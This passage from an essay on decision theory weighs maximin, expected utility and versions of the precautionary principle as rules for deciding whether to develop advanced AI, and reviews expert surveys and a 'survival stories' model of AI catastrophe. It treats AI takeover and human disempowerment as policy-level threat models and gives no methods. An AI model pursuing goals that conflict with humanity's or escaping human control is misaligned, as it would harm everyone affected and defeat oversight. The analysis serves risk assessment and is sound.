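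Arrow also thought Rawls was wrong to say that average utilitarianism assumes people don't mind risk, since the utilities already reflect how much they mind it. Harsanyi makes a similar point: if someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, then winning $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as losing $5. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks extinction would be immeasurably worse than a poor but safe future can give it a much lower utility, and expected utility will then favour caution. Using maximin as well would count the badness of extinction twice.

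### The flight and Rawls's conditions

Rawls could accept nearly everything Harsanyi wrote about the flight. Only one of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin holds there, since a fatal crash is an outcome a person could hardly accept. The other two fail because the records of past flights give a reliable probability and the person cares a great deal about having a better job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule can be irrational in many situations without being irrational in all of them.

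This reply answers Harsanyi's example, but it does much less against his broader claim that maximin is reasonable only where it roughly agrees with expected utility. Suppose that the aircraft is a new design that has never flown, and that the Chicago job is barely better than the New York one, with a utility of 100 rather than 99.9. All three conditions now hold, and staying in New York is plainly sensible. But whatever the probability of a crash, flying can't have an expected utility of more than 100, so the maximin chooser gives up at most 0.1 by staying. In general, for tables like this one, following maximin lowers expected utility by at most the difference between the best possible outcome and the guaranteed minimum, which is small by definition when the gains condition holds.

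Harsanyi's claim is therefore correct for the cases Rawls had most clearly in mind. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* goes further and calls talk of maximin a red herring. It argues that people who find anything worse than the minimum unacceptable, and don't care about anything better, will take the minimum whatever the probabilities are, so they need no special rule for uncertainty. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, also gives Harsanyi some support. He considers the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might justify eliminating them anyway.

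Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed less than their language suggests. In a postscript, Harsanyi allowed that even a utilitarian could use maximin as an approximation in many cases, such as working out tax rates, because it requires less information about people's utilities. Rawls called it a rule of thumb. The serious disagreement is about cases where the probabilities are unreliable and the possible gains are large, like a flight on the untested aircraft to a wonderful job. Rawls's conditions for using maximin aren't all met there, so anyone who wants to use it needs an argument that Rawls did not supply.

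### The arbitrariness of equal probabilities

A Bayesian still has to choose probabilities when there is no evidence, and Harsanyi proposed making them equal. Sunstein objects that without evidence, people have no reason to think the possibilities are equally likely, so this assumption is no better than a quite different one.

The AI table shows how arbitrary the results of assigning equal probabilities can be. With two states, catastrophe is 50% likely, so proceeding is worth 50, holding back is worth 60, and the chooser holds back. But the state in which humans can control advanced AI could be divided into one where control is easy and one where it is difficult but possible. If proceeding is worth 100 in both, equal probabilities for the three states make catastrophe 33% likely and proceeding worth about 67, so the chooser proceeds. The decision changes even though the chooser has learned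 nothing new about AI and has only described the possibilities in more detail.

This problem is less serious in Harsanyi's original setting, where each possibility is the life of a particular person. The number of people fixes the number of possibilities, and there is a moral reason to count everyone equally. Even there, some critics dispute the assumption of equal chances. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* argues that, in a version by the philosopher Lara Buchak, the assumption depends on information that Rawls's ideals would not allow the parties to have. Others accept equal chances or something close to them but reject Harsanyi's rule. Chung describes several principles that fall between average utility and the difference principle.

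The moral reason for using equal probabilities doesn't carry over to the choice about AI. Giving equal weight to every person's interests helps a government value the outcomes, but it doesn't help estimate whether engineers will be able to control a machine more capable than they are. The reply therefore succeeds against equal probabilities as a default estimate of AI risk, but not against expected utility. A Bayesian can base unequal probabilities on whatever evidence there is, without claiming that they are more than a best judgement.

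### Whether people should act on the probabilities they reveal

Sunstein accepts Savage's point that choices reveal probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities a good guide. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. An interviewer could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would think of acting on the answer. Sunstein adds that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, though the dogs may have no idea how dangerous a particular car is. As Sunstein understands it, Knight's uncertainty concerns what people have grounds to believe about the world, and making a choice doesn't give a person those grounds.

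This is a good answer to anyone who says that uncertainty doesn't exist because people always manage to choose. It also explains why a survey of experts' guesses about AI catastrophe might contain very little information. But it doesn't refute Savage's main argument, which doesn't require the revealed probabilities to be accurate. He showed that people whose choices fit no set of probabilities break at least one of his postulates. Even if the probabilities are baseless, that doesn't show that breaking a postulate is reasonable.

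Peres describes a simple version of an experiment associated with Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones. Another holds 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. When people can win $10 by drawing a red ball, many choose the first urn, which makes sense only if they think the second has fewer than 51 red balls and so more than 49 white ones. When they can win by drawing a white ball, many still choose the first urn, although by that estimate the second would give them a better chance. No single estimate of the second urn's contents fits both choices. People often keep this preference even after someone points out the inconsistency.

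The experiment shows that many people deliberately choose in a way that Savage's theory rules out, but it does not show whether they are right to do so. Peres suggests that people who saw the two draws as a single bet might realise that both urns offer the same expected winnings. He also cites work by the economist Ken Binmore and colleagues, who found that the preference weakens when people know that a random process free of human interference will decide the result. Some people may fear that the experimenter has rigged the second urn, which would be sensible in a laboratory but has no obvious counterpart when the unknown is a fact about nature.

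According to Peres, Savage thought his theory should apply almost entirely to "small worlds", meaning decision problems with clear boundaries and measurable subjective probabilities. For larger problems he suggested a different rule, based on how much a person might regret each choice. The future of advanced AI is hardly a small world, so a critic who appeals to Savage against maximin has to apply his theory more widely than he did. These limits don't show that maximin is right, but they do mean that Bayesians can't settle the matter simply by declaring every other approach irrational.

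### Risk aversion without probabilities

Sunstein's reply to Musgrave and Arrow follows from the same distinction. He illustrates their charge with a choice between two options. One offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Only someone with an unlimited fear of the worst would choose the second option. But that fear looks absurd because the example states the probabilities, which a chooser under Knightian uncertainty doesn't have. Sunstein therefore thinks the charge is wrong, since without probabilities nobody can say that the chooser has given up a near-certain benefit to avoid a remote danger.

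Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, similarly treats risk aversion as a consequence of his argument, not an assumption. An observer can still describe the parties' caution as risk aversion. Arrow's formula is consistent with this, because it shows that extreme risk aversion leads to the same choices as maximin, not that everyone who makes those choices is extremely risk-averse.

The reply depends on the claim that the probabilities are missing. If Savage is right that rational people always have them, the charge still stands. Sunstein also concedes that it has force under bounded uncertainty. If people know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict maximin chooser would give up almost anything to remove it, even though every figure in the range is tiny. He thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give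 at least a range. For AI, the success of the reply therefore depends on what range the evidence supports. A range from 1% to 90% would leave the reply mostly intact, while a range from one in a billion to one in a million would make the AI choice look a lot like the flight to Chicago.

### Comparing the AI choice with the flight

With the numbers used here, proceeding with AI and flying to Chicago have identical decision tables, so any reason to treat them differently must come from facts the tables leave out. One such fact is that the Chicago job starts the next day. If the employer were willing to wait, the person could take a train and lose very little. Similarly, people might lose very little if a delay brought most of the gains from AI a few years later. Waiting could still harm those who are already ill or old, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled that harm in terms of life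 expectancy.

The table below lists the features to check.

| Feature | The AI choice resembles the flight if | It differs from the flight if |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests and experience support a reliable probability or a useful range | The situation is so new that any figure is little more than a guess |
| Size of the danger | The whole credible range lies below the threshold at which holding back becomes better | The range reaches or passes that threshold |
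| Gains | People would give up something they value greatly by holding back | Advanced AI would add little to a life they already find satisfactory |
| Timing | The gains disappear unless developers proceed now | A delay would bring nearly the same gains later |
| Consent | The people at risk have agreed to take it | Most of the people at risk have had no say |
| Recovery | Survivors could learn from a failure, as investigators learn from a plane crash | Nobody would be in a position to learn or recover |

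These features don't all support the same rule. Evidence that the danger is above the threshold is a reason to hold back, but an expected-utility chooser would also accept that reason. The lack of consent may make the risk wrong to impose, whatever rule people use to compare outcomes. The case for maximin depends mainly on the rows about evidence and gains, because these correspond to the two of Rawls's conditions that the flight doesn't meet.

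Harsanyi's example also assumes that a person who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. Without that assumption, death would be the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. Likewise, the maximin argument for holding back on AI is weaker if holding back could also lead to human extinction, perhaps through another danger that AI would have helped to prevent.

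## Choosing a workable precautionary principle

Harsanyi's examples count against using maximin for every choice, which Rawls never proposed. A government or company that wants to use it for some choices still has to know which threats qualify and what to do about them. Writers on the environment have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and their many versions of the precautionary principle differ so much that two supporters of the principle may disagree about whether a threat calls for any action.

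### Manson's three parts

The philosopher Neil Manson found that every formulation of the precautionary principle has the same three parts, and Turner and Hartzell (2004) use this structure to look for gaps in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies the harm that an activity might cause. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy specifies what they should do when both conditions hold, which could range from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity.

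Three well-known formulations come from official bodies and conferences. Governments agreed on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In 2000, the European Commission published its communication on the principle, which *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) summarises as three tests.

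| Formulation | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Nobody may use the lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to human health or the environment | There is a threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
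| European Commission | Serious or irreversible harm | Scientists are uncertain about the harm | Take proportionate preventive measures if inaction carries the greater risk |

Principle 15 rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who take no precautions comply with it as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. An AI company would also comply if it refused to slow down because its rivals would overtake it.

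The Wingspread Statement does require action, but all three of its parts are vague. Turner and Hartzell describe a "threshold problem" in the knowledge condition. If the slightest sign of harm counts as a threat, every risky activity qualifies, perhaps even using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. If a threat requires strong evidence, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. The remedy is also ambiguous, because "precautionary measures" could mean abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage, or repairing it afterwards. For AI, these might mean not building a system, doing safety research first, restricting the system's access, or paying for repairs, though repair would be impossible after human extinction.

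The Commission's third test requires officials to compare the risks of acting and not acting, which may be impossible without probabilities. The damage condition is also broad enough to support very different policies. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* uses the principle to argue for legal safeguards for AI systems themselves, because nobody can rule out that such systems have interests. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could use the same principle to argue for tighter human control.

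### Weak and strong versions

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) separates weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones. Under weak versions, such as Principle 15, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid taking precautions. Under strong versions, such as the Wingspread Statement, that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions, so people who cannot rule out serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it.

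Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are incoherent, since precautions can cause harm too. Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Sunstein objects in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

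A weak precautionary principle is worth stating, despite the charge that it is trivial, because regulators have violated it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of regulators who disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection. By the time scientists had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A weak version still doesn't specify which precautions officials should take.

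The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. Manson considered a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. A standard reply is that God might punish people who believe in order to avoid punishment. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

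Some defenders respond by ignoring threats that fall below a fixed standard of evidence, called a *de minimis* threshold. Steel thinks this is not enough, because the harm from a precaution may also pass the threshold. The principle would then both support and oppose the precaution.

### Decisions, procedures and evidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sorts formulations by their function. Decision rules select an action. Procedural principles govern how people reach a decision, for example by requiring them to consider alternatives or by assigning the burden of proof. Stirling (2016) favours a procedural approach in which officials examine the claimed benefits of a technology as closely as its alleged risks. Epistemic principles concern evidence and assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, often divide the exposure that seems acceptable in animal experiments by 100 to estimate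 an acceptable exposure for humans. They do this to leave a margin for error, not necessarily because they believe humans are 100 times as sensitive as the animals.

One procedural principle, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, is to rule out every option with any chance of an outcome below a set level before comparing the rest. This would rule out proceeding with AI. It would also rule out holding back if that had even a tiny chance of ending in extinction, and the chooser would then have no options left.

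People need a decision rule, such as maximin, to choose between proceeding and holding back. Before they can apply one, they must decide how much evidence for a feared outcome they require before considering it.

### Gardiner's Rawlsian core

Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) turns Rawls's conditions into a decision rule. Gardiner begins with a choice that Sunstein quotes. Under option A, a person either receives $100 or gets shot, and under option B, the person either receives $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. A maximin chooser takes B because its worst outcome is better than A's. Sunstein notes that A might look better if the chance of being shot were known to be tiny.

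Without probabilities, B is sensible because all three of Rawls's conditions hold. The chooser doesn't know the odds, would hardly miss the extra money, and could not accept being shot. If the chooser needed exactly $100 for a life-saving drug, the condition about gains would fail, and so would the case for B.

Under Gardiner's Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, people should take precautions when the three conditions hold and the threat is credible. The credibility requirement keeps far-fetched disasters from controlling every decision. The bioethicist David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that plausibility differs from probability, so on his view the requirement doesn't bring probabilities back in. He holds that scientific arguments make a threat plausible, for example by showing that it has precedents or fits with what scientists already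 know. Häggström's argument about machines that outthink humans and have conflicting goals at least offers a mechanism that scientists can examine, unlike his story about crossing a street and setting off a global catastrophe.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. He argues that the climate system is too complex for reliable estimates of the harm, that the harm may be catastrophic, and that the expense of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. Sunstein disagrees about the expense, because he thinks much higher energy prices would probably increase poverty and unemployment. Their disagreement is about whether the conditions hold, and Gardiner considers it a merit of his principle that it focuses debate on that question.

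Gardiner also loosens the gains condition in how he treats the expense of precaution. Rawls required that the chooser care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Gardiner's test is partly whether the costs of precaution are manageable "in relation to the potential costs of climate change". Almost any loss looks small beside human extinction, so if a chooser judged the gains from AI by this comparison, the condition would hold automatically. It is a real test only if the chooser compares life with the gains to life without them.

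### Catastrophic harm, proportionality and ruin

Sunstein suggests that maximin could lead to a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which officials would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. (Hartzell, now Hartzell-Nichols, uses the same name for a different rule with eight conditions.) Sunstein thinks officials should decide whether to follow maximin by asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and what people lose by preventing it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin favours the ban, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss has good reason to allow the technology.

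Sunstein also gives a reason to keep the list of qualifying threats short. A society might face 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad outcomes whose probability is as high as 90%. If it spent heavily to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address the more likely harms.

Steel answers the dilemma objection by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. To find a suitable version, Steel first sets a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm. He then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle's recommendations are consistent.

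Someone choosing a precautionary principle for AI might start with the rule that people should hold back if proceeding could possibly cause extinction. This rule is inconsistent if holding back could possibly cause extinction too. They would next require a scientifically credible mechanism by which an action could cause extinction. If there is such a mechanism for proceeding but not for holding back, the revised rule is consistent. If there is one for both, they must require still stronger evidence, and may find that no version of the rule supports holding back.

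Among the versions of holding back compared earlier, efficiency favors delaying advanced AI until it meets a reliable standard, rather than never building it, because the delay gives the same protection and gives up less.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a "non-naive" version that confines precaution to the risk of ruin, meaning total failure from which a system cannot recover. They argue that people should not take an action that might cause severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless they are nearly certain it is safe. For local harm, they consider ordinary risk management enough. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, on Rupert Read's website, gives the example of crossing a road, where a pedestrian may die but the damage goes no further.

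Read also argues that people who keep taking a risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If each exposure has an independent probability *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

When *r* is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. Companies that release one powerful AI model after another might create such a series. These figures assume a constant risk. If the first release had a 1% risk and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never reach 2%. To rely on such a decline, developers would need evidence that their safety methods were improving that quickly.

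The principle of Taleb and colleagues has no gains condition. An AI catastrophe would clearly count as ruin, so people who accepted their principle would hold back however much good AI might do. If holding back also carried a suspected risk of ruin, they would need the same near-certainty that it was safe, and they might then be unable to justify either option.

### Triviality and the search for a core

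Gardiner's principle avoids paralysis by covering few cases, but this leaves it open to the charge that it is trivial. Sunstein observes that people who could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1 might as well pay. Steel adds that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that even rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it. The principle therefore gives little guidance when one of the conditions is relaxed.

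Steel is right about harder cases, but agreement between rival rules is still useful to a policymaker, because people can support the same precaution without first settling the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Establishing that the conditions hold is not trivial either. Anyone who wants to apply the principle to AI has to show that people would lose little they care about by holding back, which many supporters of AI would deny.

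In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), Thalos objects that no single rule captures precaution. Drawing on navigation, Thalos describes several practices that suit different stages, from first meeting a problem to resolving it, and argues that they can't be ranked from weak to strong. This counts against Gardiner's claim to have found the core of people's intuitions about precaution, but not against using his rule for one kind of decision. AI developers could use maximin to decide whether to start training a dangerous system, and different precautions, such as monitoring and staged release, once they had trained it.

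### Peterson's incoherence proof

Peterson argued in 2006 that no precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule, because any such principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the four premises of the stronger of Peterson's two proofs. A "fatal" outcome here is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution.

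- Precaution, which Peterson labels PPδ: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the chooser should prefer the other act. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the change.
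- Dominance: if one act has at least as good an outcome as another in every state of the world, the chooser does not prefer the other act.
- Total Order: the chooser can rank all the acts, and the rankings fit together, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. He considered the last three reasonable and rejected the first. His proof uses only comparisons such as "more likely", but a numerical example with two plans for developing AI shows where the four conflict.

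| Plan | Excellent future (utility 100) | Good future (utility 90) | Catastrophe (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 87% | 10% | 3% | 96 |
| Careful | 69% | 30% | 1% | 96 |

The careful plan's lower risk of catastrophe exactly makes up for its lower chance of an excellent future, so a chooser who accepts such trade-offs is indifferent between the plans. But the fast plan is three times as likely to end in catastrophe. If that counts as "sufficiently more likely", PPδ requires the chooser to prefer the careful plan.

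Boyer-Kassem rejects the proof for three reasons. First, Peterson assumes that choosers can list the possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when this is impossible. Nobody expected chlorofluorocarbons to damage the ozone layer, for example. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) offers a way to handle such surprises. The chooser adds a residual state for everything unforeseen, gives it a weight, and sets a lower limit on how much better the safe option would be in that state. If the weight is 0.2 and the limit is 60, the chooser takes the safe option unless the other option has a weighted advantage of at least 12 (0.2 × 60) in the foreseen states. Both the weight and the limit are hard to justify. This first objection also has little bearing on the AI choice, because people have already described the catastrophe they fear.

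Second, Boyer-Kassem criticizes the Archimedes premise. Supporters of precaution often think that fatal outcomes are so different in kind that no ordinary benefit can compensate for a greater chance of one. They would not accept the premise, so an argument that relies on it cannot show that their view is inconsistent.

The third problem is that PPδ ranks acts only by the probability of each act's most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear power plant and two ways of repairing it, either of which might kill the repair team. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method is fatal in five states with a probability of about 4% each, and the second is fatal in one state with a probability of 10%. PPδ recommends the first method, because 4% is less than 10%. But that method has a total risk of about 20%, so a cautious person would choose the second.

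Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers much of this by proving a similar result from weaker premises. Stewart drops Dominance and Total Order and allows for outcomes and likelihoods that the chooser cannot compare. The new precaution premise covers only acts with a single catastrophic outcome each, so the leaking plant is no longer a counterexample. In place of Archimedes, Stewart assumes only that, for at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, one of which is catastrophic, the chooser is permitted to take the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This contradicts the precaution premise, which forbids taking that act in every such pair. Anyone who keeps the precaution premise must therefore refuse all such trade-offs, whatever the benefits.

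Gardiner's principle avoids the inconsistency because it implies neither version of the precaution premise. The fast and careful plans have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The principle also applies only when people care little about the possible gains, which excludes many of the pairs of plans where a trade-off would be tempting. It is consistent partly because it does not rank two dangerous plans, so a developer choosing between them needs another rule.

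Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in order. The chooser first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility at some probability within the credible range. If more than one option is left, the chooser takes the one whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest. In the earlier example, where the chance of AI catastrophe is between 1% and 10% and holding back is worth 95, each option has the highest expected utility at some probability in the range, so both survive the first step. The lowest expected utility of proceeding is 90, which is less than 95, so the chooser holds back. Other philosophers, including Paul Bartha, reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first.

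### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Even a consistent rule can lead to bad decisions if people misjudge when it applies. According to Sunstein, Elster defended maximin for nuclear power, arguing that it suits choices where people can identify the worst case and the alternatives have equally good best outcomes. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops, like climate change, were a good case for his principle. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on the crops but described the possible harm from nuclear power as "comparatively limited and better characterized". Resilience's *Ruin is forever* reports that they recommended careful risk management for small-scale nuclear power.

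Sunstein now thinks both examples look badly out of date. He still finds the general idea useful, but he takes the examples as a warning about applying the argument to particular problems. The gains condition is doubtful in both cases. Modified crops can provide cheap nutrition for very poor people, and Elster's assumption that the alternatives are equally good fails if the alternative to a reactor is a coal plant that adds to climate change.

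Critics also doubted that the crop catastrophe was credible. In the scenario, as the Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia describes it, modified genes spread into other crops, farmers everywhere plant the result, and a new disease destroys the world's food supply. The lab objects that this doesn't account for biological constraints. Proponents cannot answer that objection with a mathematical account of ruin, because it doesn't show that the first steps towards ruin can happen.

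This record doesn't show that precaution usually goes wrong. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all. The measures they did impose were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as US warning labels on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real threats often led to serious and lasting harm. Steel's evidence supports precaution in general better than it supports a halt to AI development, because a halt would cost far more than measures like warning labels.

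### A formulation for advanced AI

A workable principle for AI can take its conditions from Rawls and Gardiner, its limit to ruin from Taleb and colleagues, and its requirements of consistency and efficiency from Steel. Under this principle, developers should hold back until they meet a safety standard if:

1. There are credible scientific reasons to think that proceeding could cause an AI catastrophe.
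2. The evidence supports neither a reliable probability of catastrophe nor a range narrow enough to settle the choice.
3. Holding back guarantees a satisfactory life, and people care little about what they would gain above it by proceeding.
4. Holding back has no credible outcome that is nearly as bad as an AI catastrophe.

If several ways of holding back give the same protection, developers should use the least costly one. Governments should review the decision as evidence arrives, which may show that the danger was never credible or was worse than they thought. The law would still have to specify how safe is safe enough and who must prove it.

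In Manson's terms, an AI catastrophe is the damage condition, the first two items on the list form the knowledge condition, and holding back is the remedy. The third and fourth items fall outside his structure. They are included because without them the principle could require people to give up enormous benefits or exchange one catastrophe for another.

If any of the four conditions fails, the maximin argument for holding back fails too, but another argument may support the same policy. For example, reliable evidence that the danger is high enough would violate the second condition but give someone who maximizes expected utility a reason to hold back.

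## Testing whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be estimated

If people can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to calculate which option is better, they have little reason to use maximin. Researchers have tried to estimate this chance by asking informed people, breaking the catastrophe into steps, and examining existing AI systems.

### Surveys and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by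 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

People who work on AI safety give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked those who planned to attend for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

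In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity and competed for prizes. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers expected the two groups to converge on good predictions, but for most of the risks they did not.

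| Who answered | When | Harm | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Tournament, specialists | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
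| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Same as above | 2% |

Some of the variation in the estimates comes from the questions. The panel's question was about the deaths of 10% of humanity, which isn't always an AI catastrophe in the sense used here because humanity could recover. It also left out a permanent loss of control in which nobody died, which would be an AI catastrophe. The safety leaders also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, while another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

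Readers can also misunderstand what a survey measures. In one question for a Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and their average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

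### What the spread of answers shows

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Half of the safety leaders gave answers between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. A commenter on that survey calculated that in the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

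Disagreement on this scale doesn't prove that nobody has a reliable estimate. If nine people guess the height of a tower and a tenth measures it, their answers will vary widely, but the tenth person's will still be reliable. With AI catastrophe, nobody can tell which estimate, if any, is reliable, because a forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to be useful. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be alive to check the forecast at all.

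Finding the best-informed expert might not help much either. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. These figures cover all the panel's questions, many of which are easier than predicting a catastrophe.

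The choice of respondents also affects the results. People who think AI is safe rarely become leaders in AI safety, and one commenter guessed that the group invited to the summit represented about 30% of thinking in the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a similar concern, that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Other surveys look more reassuring, such as one in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, reported in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* But a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

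*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned tended to know least about basic ideas in AI safety. This may be because learning about the danger makes people worry, or because worried people choose to learn about it. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, since the 11 sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* included two specialists as well as nine superforecasters.

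Forecasters' predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on 20 April and median predictions between 3 and 4 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the length of task AI completes with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length at 80% success grew equally fast, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of December, roughly twice what the panel expected. This is only a rough check, because the two measures may not grow at the same rate, but it suggests that the slow-progress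 scenario deserves less weight than it did in the spring.

### The survival-stories model

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne try to replace a single guess with several smaller ones. They start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, thinks this approach usefully makes people who are confident of survival explain what they are assuming. The model has four "survival stories":

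- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban or stop the development of such AI.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Perfect safety: powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people can reliably detect and stop it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *s* are the probabilities that each story succeeds, in the order above, then

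probability of destruction = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

Each probability has to assume that the earlier stories have already failed. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Survival story | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 30% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 5% |
| Alignment | 80% | 20% |
| Perfect safety | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of destruction | 2.2% | 58% |

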